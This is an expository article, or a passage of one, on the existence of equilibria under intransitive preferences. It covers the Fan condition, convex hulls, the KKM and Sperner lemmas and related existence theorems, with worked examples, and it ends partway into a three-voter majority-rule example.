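# Intransitive preferences and the existence of equilibrium: the Fan condition, convex hulls and preference cycles

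## Preference, cycles and what counts as an equilibrium

An agent has intransitive preferences if they prefer x to y and y to z but do not prefer x to z. Economic theory mostly rules out such preferences by assumption. Vartiainen writes in *Cognitive equilibrium* that many economists would equate transitivity with rationality. The usual argument is that a decision maker without transitive preferences cannot reason their way to an optimal choice. The same concern extends to games, markets and elections, where an equilibrium is a position from which no preferred move is available. When preferences can form a cycle, sometimes no such position exists. But work beginning with the mathematician Ky Fan in 1961 shows that an equilibrium can exist without transitivity, under conditions of a different kind.

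### Preference as a relation

Economists treat preference as a comparison between two things. Border (2012) points out in *Introductory Notes on Preference and Rational Choice* that "I prefer to ride my motorcycle" has no meaning in the theory until the speaker names the alternative. Border's working interpretation is that someone who prefers x to y will choose x when offered the two.

Strict preference excludes ties. The preferred set of x, written P(x), is the set of all options that an agent strictly prefers to x. For someone who has £50 and only wants more money, P(£50) consists of every larger sum on offer.

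A strict preference is irreflexive if the agent never prefers an option to itself, so that x is never a member of P(x). It is transitive if an agent who prefers x to y and y to z always prefers x to z. A cycle is a finite chain of options that ends where it started, in which the agent strictly prefers each option to the one before. Preferences with no cycles are acyclic.

Transitivity and irreflexivity together rule out cycles. Suppose an agent prefers b to a, c to b, and a to c. By transitivity, the first two preferences imply that the agent prefers c to a. Since the agent also prefers a to c, transitivity implies that the agent prefers a to itself, which irreflexivity forbids. Longer cycles lead to the same contradiction through repeated use of transitivity.

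Acyclic preferences need not be transitive. Someone with three job offers might prefer the second to the first because of the pay, prefer the third to the second because of the hours, and have no preference between the third and the first. Transitivity fails because it would require them to prefer the third to the first. But there is no cycle, because they prefer neither of the other jobs to the third. Given irreflexivity, acyclicity is therefore a strictly weaker assumption than transitivity, and it is enough for many of the results that people usually credit to transitivity.

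### Unbeaten options, and why an equilibrium is one

A maximal element, or unbeaten option, is an option x for which P(x) is empty, meaning that no available option is strictly better. Border reserves "greatest" for an option that is at least as good as every other. In Border's example, someone who does not rank holidays in Cork and Ayr against each other, even as equally good, has two maximal elements and no greatest one. When preferences rank every pair, the maximal and greatest elements are the same, even if the preferences are intransitive. The existence question below is about maximal elements.

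For a single person choosing from a menu, an equilibrium is the same as a maximal element. In a game, a Nash equilibrium is a list of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing their own strategy alone. In a survey of existence theorems in *Climate Change, Collapse and Social Choice Theory*, Schofield (2015) shows how to express this as a maximal element too. For any list x, each player has a set of lists that they prefer to x and that differ from x only in their own strategy. Pooling these sets across players gives the lists that are preferred to x under a single combined relation. The list x is a Nash equilibrium exactly when the pool is empty, which means that x is a maximal element of the combined relation.

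The pooled relation is generally not transitive, even when every player's preferences are. Suppose two players each lay down a coin, and the first wins if the faces match while the second wins if they differ. From heads–heads, the second player wants to move to heads–tails, and from there the first player wants to move to tails–tails. But the pooled relation does not rank heads–heads against tails–tails, because no single player can change both coins. From tails–tails, the second player moves to tails–heads and the first moves back to heads–heads, so the improving moves form a cycle through all four positions. This happens even though each player's preferences are transitive, with winning ranked above losing. Treating equilibrium as an unbeaten option therefore requires an existence result that works without transitivity, whether or not individuals are rational.

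Competitive equilibrium can be treated the same way. It consists of prices and a bundle of goods for each consumer, such that the bundles add up to the total supply and nobody can afford anything they prefer to what they have. One way to express this in terms of improving moves is to add a fictitious player who sets the prices and prefers those that put a higher value on whatever is in excess demand. Ted Bergstrom's *The Existence of Maximal Elements and Equilibria in the Absence of Transitivity* (1975) uses a single relation, chosen so that the existence of a maximal element implies the existence of a competitive equilibrium. In the abstract of *When Non-transitive Relations Take Maxima and Competitive Equilibria Can't Be Beat*, Bergstrom recounts that journal referees were unimpressed and that he left the result in his desk for 15 years.

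In a vote, y beats x when every member of some winning coalition prefers y to x. Under majority rule, any majority is a winning coalition. The core is the set of options that no other option beats, and a voting equilibrium is any option in the core.

### Finite menus

On a finite menu, acyclicity is enough for an unbeaten option to exist, even if preferences are not transitive. Suppose the agent starts at any option and keeps moving to one they strictly prefer to the current one, stopping when nothing beats it. Returning to an earlier option would complete a cycle, which acyclicity rules out. With n options, the agent must therefore stop after at most n − 1 moves, at an option that nothing beats.

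Rock-paper-scissors is the standard example of a preference cycle with no maximal option. Suppose an agent prefers paper to rock, scissors to paper, and rock to scissors. Then P(rock) contains paper, P(paper) contains scissors, and P(scissors) contains rock. No preferred set is empty, so an agent who keeps switching to a preferred option never stops.

This is easy to miss when looking only at pairs. Border describes a chooser who takes x from {x, y}, y from {y, z} and z from {x, z}. If the chooser only ever faces two options at a time, every choice is the best available under a single relation, so the chooser is rational in Border's technical sense, though not in the stricter sense that also requires transitivity. When all three options are on one menu, none of them is best under that relation.

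However, a menu can contain a cycle and still have an unbeaten option. If we add a fourth object to rock-paper-scissors and the agent prefers it to the other three, it is maximal even though the other three still form a cycle. Acyclicity is sufficient for *every* finite sub-menu to have an unbeaten option, and it is necessary because a sub-menu that consists only of the members of a cycle has none. For an equilibrium to exist on one given menu, acyclicity is sufficient but not necessary, and most of the theory of intransitive equilibrium depends on its not being necessary.

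### Menus with infinitely many options

Prices, quantities and tax rates vary continuously, so there can be infinitely many options, and moving repeatedly to a better one need not end. For example, if the options are all the whole numbers and the agent prefers larger ones, the preference is transitive but no option is maximal. Existence theorems therefore also need assumptions about the set of options and about continuity.

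The assumption about the menu is compactness. For sets of points on a line, in a plane or in any space with finitely many dimensions, a compact set is one that is bounded and includes its own edges. The interval from 0 to 1, with both endpoints, is compact. Remove the endpoint 1 and it is not, and neither is the set of all numbers from 0 upwards. An agent who prefers larger numbers has an unbeaten option in the first of these sets, namely 1, and none in the other two. The general definition is more abstract: whenever a collection of open sets covers a compact set, finitely many of them already cover it. (An open set on a line is one in which every point has some room on both sides.)

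The continuity assumption is that preferences have open lower sections, meaning that for each option y, the set of options to which the agent prefers y is open. If the agent prefers y to x, then the agent also prefers y to everything sufficiently close to x. For example, if an agent chooses a number from 0 to 1 and prefers larger numbers, the options worse than 0.7 are those from 0 up to but not including 0.7. This set is open within the interval, even though it contains the endpoint 0, because the menu has no options below 0. The assumption fails if the agent otherwise prefers larger numbers but regards exactly 1 as the worst option. The options worse than 0.7 then include 1 but not the numbers just below it, so the set is not open. There is also no unbeaten option, since 1 is worse than every other number and each number below 1 has a better one just above it. The menu is compact and the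 preference is transitive, so the lack of an unbeaten option is due to the discontinuity at 1.

Under both assumptions, the finite result still holds. Bergstrom's *Maximal elements of Acyclic Relations on Compact Sets* contains a proof that a continuous acyclic relation has a maximal element on any compact set, and Schofield credits a version to Mark Walker (1977). Suppose that every option on the menu were beaten by another. Then the lower sections would cover the menu. Since they are open and the menu is compact, finitely many of them would cover it, say those of y₁, …, yₙ. Each of these n options is on the menu, so it would lie in one of the n lower sections and be beaten by another of the n options. Then y₁, …, yₙ would form a finite menu with no unbeaten option, which acyclicity rules out.

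Continuity can force substantive conclusions about behaviour when the menu is connected, meaning all in one piece. Khan and Uyanık (2018) collect results of this kind in *Topological Connectedness and Behavioral Assumptions on Preferences*. One of them, from David Schmeidler in 1971, shows that if the relation "at least as good as" on such a menu is transitive, continuous and not indifferent throughout, it must rank every pair of options. The continuity in that theorem is stronger than open lower sections because it restricts weak preference as well as strict. Suppose an agent scores options on two scales and prefers one to another only when it is higher on both. This strict preference is transitive and has open lower sections, but it leaves many pairs unranked.

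A set is convex if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. The interval from 0 to 1 is convex, but the set containing only 0 and 1 is not. The convex hull of a set A, written Con A, is the set of all weighted averages of finitely many points of A, with non-negative weights that sum to one. For example, the convex hull of the two points 0.2 and 0.9 is the interval from 0.2 to 0.9. It contains 0.5, which is four sevenths of 0.2 plus three sevenths of 0.9.

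### Why economists gave up transitivity

Economists weakened their assumptions about preferences partly for the sake of parsimony. HET Website's *Incomplete and Intransitive Preferences* invokes Ockham's razor to argue that the main propositions of equilibrium theory should be proved from as few assumptions as possible. Balasko and Tvede (2009), in *General Equilibrium without Utility Functions*, describe how these assumptions were gradually weakened. Léon Walras gave each consumer a numerical utility that was the sum of the utilities from each good. Vilfredo Pareto showed that a ranking was enough, meaning preferences that are complete (they rank every pair) and transitive. Schmeidler then proved that equilibrium exists without completeness in economies with a continuum of consumers, and several authors, including David Gale and Andreu Mas-Colell, dropped transitivity as well.

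The other motive was that transitivity seems to fail in cases where nobody has made an obvious mistake. The mildest cases concern indifference. Border is indifferent between n and n + 1 micrograms of sugar in his coffee, for every n, but not between one microgram and ten million. His indifference is not transitive because he cannot taste a difference of one microgram. Border still holds that *strict* preference must be transitive on any sensible reading, and the coffee example is not evidence against this.

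In *Transitivity of preferences and well-known counterexamples*, Edward retells a case from the philosopher Warren Quinn. A medical device delivers electric current at settings from 0 to 1000, and the patient cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings. Each day he can move up one setting and receive £10,000. He prefers each setting, with its money, to the one before, but he would rather be at 0 with nothing than at 1000 with £10 million. These strict preferences form a cycle that includes all 1,001 settings.

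Choice on several attributes produces cycles with far fewer. Edward cites the philosopher Johanna Thoma, who imagines choosing between three apartments:

| Apartment | Size | View | Commute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 40 m² | garden | 5 minutes |
| B | 70 m² | skyline, lake and woods | 60 minutes |
| C | 100 m² | brick wall | 30 minutes |

Thoma prefers B to A for its size and view, C to B for its size and commute, and A to C for its commute and view. Each winner is better on two of the three attributes. A fixed exchange rate between attributes, such as how many square metres a minute of commuting is worth, would remove the cycle. But anyone who objects that she ought to have such a rate must explain why rationality requires one, and that is close to the point in dispute.

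With three voters in place of the three attributes, the example becomes the Marquis de Condorcet's eighteenth-century paradox of voting. Each voter has a transitive ranking, but the majority prefers B to A, C to B and A to C. Transitivity is hardest to defend as a requirement for groups, since a group has no single mind that could be at fault. The case is stronger for individuals, and the best-known argument is the money pump, in which a trader takes someone with cyclic preferences round the cycle one swap at a time and charges for each swap.

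Acyclicity can replace transitivity for the coffee drinker, but the preferences in the patient, apartment and voter examples are cyclic. A condition that covers them must allow some cycles and still guarantee that at least one option on the menu is unbeaten. No condition can do this when the menu is just the three members of a cycle. It is possible when the options form a convex set, and Fan's theorem uses the condition that no option lies in the convex hull of the options preferred to it.

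## The Fan condition and the theorem that uses it

The Fan condition requires that no option x lie in Con P(x). If an agent's preferences satisfy this condition and have open lower sections, every compact convex menu contains an unbeaten option. The theorem does not require the preferences to be transitive, acyclic or complete.

### Fan's version and the later version

Fan (1961) proved the original result as a lemma in *A generalization of Tychonoff's fixed point theorem*. Border states it as follows in *Fixed point theory*. Let K be a compact convex set, and let E be a closed set of pairs (x, y) of points in K that includes every pair (x, x). Suppose that for each y, the points x for which (x, y) is not in E form a convex set. Then there is some y in K such that (x, y) is in E for every x in K.

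To turn this into a statement about preferences, let E consist of the pairs (x, y) in which the agent does not prefer x to y. The lemma then says that there is some y to which the agent prefers nothing, which is an unbeaten option. Its assumptions become the following:

- The agent never prefers an option to itself.
- Each preferred set P(x) is convex.
- The preference has an open graph, meaning that if the agent prefers y to x, they also prefer everything sufficiently close to y to everything sufficiently close to x.

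Hugo Sonnenschein (1971) and Ted Bergstrom (1975) generalised the result, and economists now usually call their version Fan's theorem. This version replaces the open graph with open lower sections, and the assumptions about P(x) with the single requirement that x is not in Con P(x). This requirement is the Fan condition, which Schofield calls semi-convexity.

Fan's assumptions imply the Fan condition. A convex set is its own convex hull, so if P(x) is convex and does not contain x, neither does Con P(x). But the Fan condition can also hold when P(x) is not convex. Suppose someone is choosing a number from 0 to 1, and the only numbers they prefer to 0 are those between 0.3 and 0.4 and those between 0.7 and 0.8. P(0) is in two pieces, so it is not convex. Its convex hull runs from 0.3 to 0.8 and does not contain 0.

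An open graph implies open lower sections, but again the converse is false. Suppose a planner chooses how much of a tunnel to dig, from 0 (none) to 1 (all), and only a complete tunnel is useful. The planner prefers 1 to every smaller number and is indifferent between the smaller numbers. The options worse than 1 are those from 0 up to but not including 1, which form an open set within the menu. No option is worse than any other y, and the empty set is open, so the preference has open lower sections. It does not have an open graph, because the planner prefers a complete tunnel to half a tunnel but is indifferent between half a tunnel and any longer but incomplete one. Only the later version of the theorem therefore covers this planner.

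### What the condition requires

The Fan condition requires that a weighted average of options is never worse than every option it averages. Someone who would rather have either a glass of beer or a glass of milk than a glass of half beer and half milk violates the condition, even if their preferences are transitive.

On an interval, the convex hull of P(x) contains x exactly when P(x) contains x itself or has members on both sides of x. So the Fan condition holds when all the improvements on x lie on one side of x. An agent can want to move up from some options and down from others, but not both up and down from the same option.

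This leaves room for cycles. Suppose someone can set a thermostat anywhere from 15 to 25 degrees and has the following strict preferences and no others:

- They prefer every setting strictly between 18 and 19 to every setting strictly between 16 and 17.
- They prefer every setting strictly between 22 and 23 to every setting strictly between 18 and 19.
- They prefer every setting strictly between 16 and 17 to every setting strictly between 22 and 23.

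The settings 16.5, 18.5 and 22.5 form a cycle. But each of 16.5 and 18.5 has improvements only above it, and 22.5 has improvements only below it. The preferences satisfy the Fan condition and have open lower sections.

In this example, 20 degrees is unbeaten because the agent does not rank it against anything. The theorem makes the stronger claim that if the agent fills in the missing comparisons in any way that preserves the two assumptions, some setting will still be unbeaten.

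On an interval, this has a short proof. Let U be the set of settings from which the agent would like to move up, and let D be the set from which they would like to move down. Both sets are open because the preference has open lower sections, and the Fan condition ensures that they do not overlap. If every setting were beaten, U and D would together cover the interval. U would contain 15 degrees, since any improvement on it is higher, and D would contain 25 degrees, since any improvement on it is lower. But an interval cannot be divided into two non-empty open sets that do not overlap, so some setting must be unbeaten.

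The same argument applies between 18.5, where the agent wants more heat, and 22.5, where the agent wants less. At least one setting between them must be unbeaten, even though 18.5 and 22.5 both belong to a cycle.

### The KKM lemma

With two or more dimensions, the agent might want to move in many directions, so the proof can no longer rely only on the menu being in one piece. It instead uses the KKM lemma, which Bronisław Knaster, Kazimierz Kuratowski and Stefan Mazurkiewicz published in 1929.

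In two dimensions, the lemma concerns a triangle with corners a₁, a₂ and a₃, and three closed sets F₁, F₂ and F₃. It assumes that:

- each corner aᵢ belongs to the set Fᵢ with the same number,
- each point on the side between aᵢ and aⱼ belongs to Fᵢ or Fⱼ (or both), and
- each point of the triangle belongs to at least one of the three sets.

The conclusion is that some point belongs to all three sets.

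Border derives the KKM lemma from a result about labels that Emanuel Sperner proved in 1928. The triangle is divided into small triangles that meet along whole edges, and every corner of every small triangle gets a label of 1, 2 or 3. The corner aᵢ of the large triangle must have label i, and any labelled point on the side between aᵢ and aⱼ must have label i or j. Points in the interior can have any label. Sperner's lemma is that the number of small triangles with all three labels is odd, so there is at least one.

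Border gives a proof by Harold Kuhn that works in any number of dimensions. For a triangle, the proof relies on counting "doors", which are edges with label 1 at one end and label 2 at the other. A small triangle with all three labels has one door, a small triangle with only the labels 1 and 2 has two, and every other small triangle has none. The number of doors summed over all the small triangles is therefore odd exactly when the number of small triangles with all three labels is odd.

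The total counts each interior door twice, because two small triangles share it, and each boundary door once. The boundary doors are all on the side between a₁ and a₂, since neither of the other sides has both label 1 and label 2. Along that side, the labels start at 1 and end at 2, so they change an odd number of times. The number of boundary doors is therefore odd, so the total is odd, and so is the number of small triangles with all three labels.

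To prove the KKM lemma, we give each point v a label i such that v belongs to Fᵢ. The lemma's assumptions let us do this while following Sperner's rules. For example, a point on the side between a₁ and a₂ belongs to F₁ or F₂, so it can have label 1 or 2. By Sperner's lemma, some small triangle has one corner in each of the three sets. We repeat this with smaller and smaller triangles. Because the large triangle is compact, some sequence of these small triangles closes in on a single point z. Points of F₁ lie arbitrarily close to z, and F₁ is closed, so z belongs to F₁. For the same reason, z belongs to F₂ and F₃.

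Fan extended the lemma from the corners of a triangle to any collection of points, including an infinite one. Suppose each point x in the collection has a closed set F(x), and at least one of these sets is compact. Suppose also that for any finitely many points x₁, …, xₙ in the collection, the sets F(x₁), …, F(xₙ) together cover the convex hull of those points. Then some point belongs to every F(x).

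For finitely many points, this follows from the KKM lemma. It extends to infinitely many points because, in a compact set, a family of closed subsets has a common point whenever every finite subfamily does.

### Proof of the theorem

For each option x, let R(x) be the set of options y such that the agent does not prefer x to y. An option that belongs to every R(x) is unbeaten, because the agent prefers nothing to it. The theorem therefore follows if the sets R(x) have a point in common, which the proof shows in three steps.

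1. **Each R(x) is compact.** The options outside R(x) are those to which the agent prefers x. They form an open set because the preference has open lower sections. R(x) is therefore closed, and a closed subset of a compact menu is compact.
2. **The sets R(x₁), …, R(xₙ) cover the convex hull of x₁, …, xₙ.** Let y be any weighted average of these options. Since the menu is convex, y is on it. If y were in none of the sets R(x₁), …, R(xₙ), the agent would prefer every one of x₁, …, xₙ to y. Then x₁, …, xₙ would all belong to P(y), and their average y would belong to Con P(y), which the Fan condition rules out.
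3. **Some option belongs to every R(x).** This is Fan's extension of the KKM lemma, and steps 1 and 2 show that its assumptions hold.

The conditions of the KKM lemma have a simple meaning when three options form the corners of a triangle. The corner x₁ belongs to R(x₁) because the agent does not prefer x₁ to itself. A point on the side between x₁ and x₂ belongs to R(x₁) or R(x₂) because an average of two options cannot be worse than both. A point inside the triangle belongs to one of the three sets because it cannot be worse than all three corners. By the lemma, the triangle therefore contains an option that none of the three corners beats.

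The proof uses only how the agent compares each average with the options that went into it, so the agent's preferences among x₁, x₂ and x₃ themselves can form a cycle.

### The fixed-point form

The theorem is often stated differently. If the menu is compact and convex, P has open lower sections, and every P(x) is non-empty and convex, then P has a fixed point, which is an x that belongs to P(x). This is called the Fan–Browder theorem, after Fan and Felix Browder, who published it in 1968. *KKM Maps and Fixed Point Theorems* describes it as a reformulation of Fan's lemma.

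If every P(x) is convex and no x belongs to P(x), then the Fan condition holds, and by the existence theorem some P(x) is empty. So if every P(x) is convex and nonempty, some x must belong to P(x). If P(x) is the set of options the agent prefers to x, the sets are all nonempty when every option is beaten by another. A fixed point is then absurd, because the agent would prefer x to itself.

Yannelis and Prabhakar (1983) prove the Fan–Browder theorem directly in *Existence of Maximal Elements and Equilibria in Linear Topological Spaces*. Since for every option there is some option the agent prefers to it, the same compactness argument as for acyclic preferences gives finitely many options y₁, …, yₙ such that, for every x on the menu, the agent prefers at least one of them to x.

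With acyclic preferences, the next step is to find an unbeaten option among y₁, …, yₙ. Yannelis and Prabhakar instead take averages. For each x, they give y₁, …, yₙ weights that sum to one, with a positive weight on yᵢ only if the agent prefers yᵢ to x. They can choose weights that vary continuously with x because the lower sections are open. Let g(x) be the average of y₁, …, yₙ with these weights.

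Brouwer's fixed-point theorem says that any continuous function from a compact convex set in finitely many dimensions to itself has a fixed point, so g(x) = x for some x. This x is an average of options that the agent prefers to x, and since P(x) is convex, x belongs to P(x).

Every value of g lies in the convex hull of the finitely many points y₁, …, yₙ, which is finite-dimensional even if the menu is not. The theorem therefore holds for menus of any dimension, so an option could be, for example, a plan that specifies consumption at every future moment.

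The existence theorem does not assume that P(x) is convex, as the Fan–Browder theorem requires, so Yannelis and Prabhakar apply the Fan–Browder theorem to Con P(x) instead. They first show that taking convex hulls preserves open lower sections. Suppose y is an average of y₁, …, yₙ, all of which the agent prefers to x. The agent also prefers each yᵢ to everything sufficiently close to x. Because there are only finitely many yᵢ, the agent prefers all of them to every x′ in some neighbourhood of x, so y belongs to Con P(x′) for every such x′. If every option were beaten, the Fan–Browder theorem would then give an x in Con P(x), which the Fan condition rules out.

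This proof derives Fan's theorem from Brouwer's, and Border shows that Brouwer's theorem also follows from Fan's. Let f be a continuous function that maps a compact convex set into itself. Suppose an agent at x prefers the options that are closer to f(x) than x is. The set of options preferred to x is convex and doesn't contain x, and the preference has an open graph. Fan's theorem therefore implies that some x is unbeaten. This x must satisfy f(x) = x, because otherwise f(x) would be closer to itself than x is, and the agent would prefer it to x.

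Preferences of this kind can be intransitive. For example, if f(x) = 1 − x on the interval from 0 to 1, the agent always wants to be at the mirror image of their current position. At 0.2 they prefer 0.8, and at 0.8 they prefer 0.2. The theorem allows this cycle of length two because it does not assume that preferring y to x rules out preferring x to y. At 0.5, the agent is already at their target, so 0.5 is unbeaten.

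### Weaker continuity assumptions

If the menu has finitely many dimensions, the theorem holds under lower hemi-continuity, which is a weaker assumption than open lower sections. Suppose the agent prefers y to x. Open lower sections means that they must also prefer y to every option sufficiently close to x. Lower hemi-continuity only requires that, for every neighbourhood of y, each option sufficiently close to x is worse than some option in that neighbourhood, not necessarily y.

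Yannelis and Prabhakar show that open lower sections imply lower hemi-continuity but not the reverse. A stricter version of the agent who wants to be at their mirror image prefers only 1 − x to x, except at 0.5, where they prefer nothing. They prefer 0.8 to 0.2 but not to 0.21, because the only option they prefer to 0.21 is 0.79. The set of options to which they prefer 0.8 contains only 0.2, so it is not open. But the preferred option changes continuously with x, so the preference is lower hemi-continuous.

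Yannelis and Prabhakar mention budget sets as an economic example. If a consumer can only just afford a bundle of goods, the slightest rise in price makes it unaffordable, but there is always a slightly smaller bundle they can still afford.

The proof uses Michael's selection theorem, which Ernest Michael published in 1956. Suppose each x is assigned a non-empty convex set in a finite-dimensional space, and these sets vary lower hemi-continuously with x. Then we can pick one point from each set so that the chosen point varies continuously with x.

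Suppose that no option is unbeaten. Then Con P(x) is non-empty and convex for every x, and it is lower hemi-continuous because P is. By Michael's theorem, there is a continuous function f with f(x) in Con P(x) for every x. By Brouwer's theorem, f(x) = x for some x. This x belongs to Con P(x), which contradicts the Fan condition.

In infinite-dimensional spaces, Michael's theorem requires more of the sets, for instance that they are closed. Laraki's *Coalitional Equilibria of Strategic Games* (2009) states a version of the existence theorem for such spaces, which requires x to lie outside the closure of Con P(x), meaning the convex hull together with its boundary. This requirement rules out some ordinary preferences, although Laraki describes it as a slight strengthening of the Fan condition. For example, if an agent prefers larger numbers, the improvements on 0.5 are the numbers above 0.5,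 and the closure of this set contains 0.5. When applying the theorem to games, Laraki avoids this problem by counting only improvements that gain a player at least some fixed amount, then letting that amount shrink to zero.

Border's statement of the theorem weakens open lower sections in another way, which works in any number of dimensions. It requires only that if anything beats x, some single option beats both x and everything sufficiently close to x. Khan and Uyanık (2020), in *The Yannelis-Prabhakar Theorem on Upper Semi-Continuous Selections in Paracompact Spaces*, call this the local intersection property and trace it to a 1977 paper by Tarafdar.

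Neither this property nor lower hemi-continuity implies the other. The fussy agent's preferences are lower hemi-continuous but lack the local intersection property, because no single option beats both 0.2 and its neighbours. Conversely, suppose the tunnel planner has one additional preference, for 0.9 over 0.5. A complete tunnel still beats every other option, so the local intersection property holds. But lower hemi-continuity fails at 0.5, because nothing close to 0.9 beats 0.49 or 0.51.

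### Menus that are not compact

The Fan condition and continuity do not guarantee an unbeaten option without the assumptions about the menu. Suppose an agent prefers larger numbers and the menu runs from 0 up to but not including 1. The menu is convex and the preference has an open graph. All the improvements on each x lie above x, so the Fan condition holds. Yet every option is beaten by a larger one. R(x) consists of the numbers from x up to but not including 1. Any finitely many of these sets have a point in common, but no number belongs to all of them, so step 3 of the proof fails.

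The menu need not be compact, however, if it has a compact subset D such that every option outside D is worse than something in D. Border proves this for convex menus in finitely many dimensions that are the union of a sequence of compact sets. These include all closed convex menus, such as the numbers from 0 upwards. For example, someone salting a soup could add any amount, but for them every amount above 20 grams is worse than some amount below it.

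Border's proof applies the existence theorem to larger and larger compact convex parts of the menu, all of which contain D. Each part has an option that nothing else in that part beats. This option must be in D, since every option outside D loses to some option in D. Because D is compact, a sequence of these unbeaten options converges to a limit in D. If an option z beat the limit, it would also beat every option close enough to the limit. But once the parts are large enough to include z, they have unbeaten options arbitrarily close to the limit, and z cannot beat those. So nothing on the menu beats the limit.

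Yannelis (1985), in *Maximal Elements over Non-Compact Subsets of Linear Topological Spaces*, proves a similar theorem that also holds in infinite dimensions. The theorem assumes that the menu is closed and convex, and that a single option y₀ belongs to Con P(x) for every x outside some compact set. This means y₀ must be a weighted average of options the agent prefers to x, but the agent does not have to prefer y₀ itself.

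Neither result helps with the menu from 0 up to but not including 1, because any compact part of it has a largest number, and nothing in that part beats the larger numbers outside it.

### Menus that are not convex

Yannelis wrote the 1985 paper partly to correct a theorem stated by Mehta that did not require the menu to be convex. The counterexample is a menu of two options, a and b, where the agent prefers each to the other. Each option's preferred set contains only the other option, so it is convex and excludes the option itself. Every subset of a finite menu counts as open, so continuity also holds, but neither option is unbeaten.

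Rock-paper-scissors gives a counterexample in which no two options are each preferred to the other. Let the three options be the corners of a triangle. P(rock) contains only paper, so its convex hull is also just paper and does not contain rock. The same is true at the other corners, so the cycle satisfies the Fan condition. The theorem does not apply because the menu contains only the corners, not the whole triangle.

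The result can fail even when there are no gaps between the options. Suppose the options are the points of a circle, and the agent prefers y to x if y is less than a quarter-turn clockwise from x. The circle is compact and connected, and the preference has an open graph. The Fan condition holds because the convex hull of any set of points on a circle contains no other points of that circle. But every option is beaten by another a little further clockwise.

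The proof fails at step 2 because averages of different points on the circle lie inside it, where there are no options. If the menu also includes the inside of the circle, the theorem applies again. If an agent keeps their clockwise preferences on the edge, some point inside the circle must be unbeaten however they rank the new options, as long as their preferences have open lower sections and satisfy the Fan condition.

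A result of this kind can hold even when the menu is not convex. *Existence of Equilibrium on a Manifold* (Schofield 1983) shows that a local version of the Fan condition guarantees a local kind of equilibrium on some curved spaces, depending on their topological type. The clockwise preference shows that a circle is not one of those spaces.

### Preferences that are not continuous

The counterexample for continuity is again the agent who prefers larger numbers from 0 to 1 but regards exactly 1 as the worst option. These preferences satisfy the Fan condition because the improvements on any x below 1 all lie above x, and the improvements on 1 all lie below it. Step 1 of the proof fails because, for any x between 0 and 1, R(x) consists of the numbers from x up to but not including 1, so it is not closed.

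Lower hemi-continuity also fails. The agent prefers 0.25 to 1 but does not prefer 0.25, or anything close to it, to 0.99. Transitivity therefore cannot replace continuity, even when the agent can rank every pair of options and satisfies the Fan condition.

The theorem's remaining assumption is the Fan condition. If it fails, there may be no unbeaten option even when the other assumptions hold. One example is majority voting by three people whose favourite points form a triangle.

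## What a breach of the Fan condition does and does not imply

Given a compact convex menu and open lower sections, the Fan condition is sufficient for an unbeaten option to exist, but it is not necessary. A preference that breaches it may still leave some option unbeaten, most often because the preference has no cycles.

### Acyclic preferences

An acyclic preference with open lower sections has an unbeaten option on every non-empty compact menu. Bergstrom proved this result, known as the Bergstrom–Walker theorem, in *Maximal elements of Acyclic Relations on Compact Sets* in 1975, and Walker proved a more general form in 1977. Quartieri (2021), in *Existence of maximals via right traces*, traces early versions back to Schmeidler in 1969.

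The proof uses a finite list of options. If every option on the menu lost to another, compactness would give a list y₁, …, yₙ such that every option on the menu loses to something on the list. The listed options are on the menu too, so each of them would also lose to something on the list, and the list would therefore contain a cycle.

The menu need not be convex. Quartieri recounts that Walker was interested in whole families of menus, because a consumer's budget set changes with prices and income. If some goods come only in whole units, these budget sets are not convex, so the Bergstrom–Walker theorem applies to them but Fan's theorem does not.

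The Fan condition cannot replace acyclicity here. In the thermostat example, 20 degrees is unbeaten on the full range, but if the menu shrinks to 16.5, 18.5 and 22.5 degrees, each of the three loses to another. Quartieri uses an example of the same form to show that convex preferred sets are not enough for the Bergstrom–Walker theorem.

The members of any cycle form a compact menu with no unbeaten option, so we have to rule out all cycles to guarantee an unbeaten option on every compact menu. The Fan condition can allow cycles because it gives this guarantee only for convex menus.

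### When every option loses to another

Suppose a compact convex menu has no unbeaten option, even though the preference has open lower sections. Then the Fan condition fails somewhere, by Fan's theorem, and the preference has a cycle, by the Bergstrom–Walker theorem.

The same finite list of options y₁, …, yₙ produces both the preference cycle and the breach of the Fan condition. The cycle runs through options on the list. The breach occurs at the fixed point in Yannelis and Prabhakar's proof, which is an average of options on the list, each of which beats it. This point need not be in the cycle.

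So if an agent with transitive strict preferences has no unbeaten option, the explanation must be that the menu is not compact or that the preferences lack open lower sections, not that they breach the Fan condition.

An unbeaten option can exist even when a preference breaches the Fan condition or has a cycle. The table covers preferences with open lower sections on a compact convex menu.

| Fan condition | Cycles | Is some option unbeaten? | Example |
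| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Holds | None | Yes, by either theorem | Preferring larger numbers from 0 to 1 |
| Holds | Some | Yes, by Fan's theorem | The thermostat with a cycle through 16.5, 18.5 and 22.5 |
| Fails | None | Yes, by the Bergstrom–Walker theorem | Preferring numbers with larger squares from −1 to 1 |
| Fails | Some | It depends on the preference | Three voters in a disc (no), or the thermostat with an extra preference (yes) |

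The last row adds a preference for every setting strictly between 15 and 16 over every setting strictly between 18 and 19. The agent at 18.5 degrees now wants to move down to 15.5 and also up to 22.5, so the Fan condition fails. The cycle remains, but 20 degrees is still unbeaten because the agent does not rank it against any other setting. A breach and a cycle in the same preference are therefore not enough to show that there is no equilibrium.

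### A breach without a cycle

Suppose an agent chooses a number from −1 to 1 and has the utility function u(x) = x². They prefer y to x exactly when y² is larger than x².

P(0) contains every option except 0. Its convex hull is the whole interval from −1 to 1, so 0 lies in Con P(0) and the Fan condition fails. Yet the preference is transitive and complete, and it has open lower sections because u is continuous. The options −1 and 1 are both unbeaten.

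The Fan condition fails at every option except the two unbeaten ones, −1 and 1. For any x strictly between them, P(x) consists of the numbers further from 0 than x is, on both sides, so its convex hull is again the whole interval, which contains x.

For preferences with a utility function, the Fan condition holds exactly when the function is quasi-concave, meaning that the utility of an average is never below the lowest utility among the options it averages. The function x² is not quasi-concave because it has a valley at 0, and the utility of the agent who wants beer or milk but not a mixture has a similar valley. Every continuous function on a compact set has a highest point, even if it also has a valley.

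### Three voters and no unbeaten option

Now suppose that Ann, Ben and Cara vote by majority on two budget items. The options are the points of a disc of radius 1 around (0, 0), where the two coordinates are the changes in the two items. Each voter has an ideal point on the edge of the disc and prefers points that are nearer to it:

- Ann's ideal point is (0, 1).
- Ben's is (−√3/2, −1/2).
- Cara's is (√3/2, −1/2).

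The three ideal points form an equilateral triangle with sides of length √3, or about 1.73. One option beats another if at least two voters prefer it.

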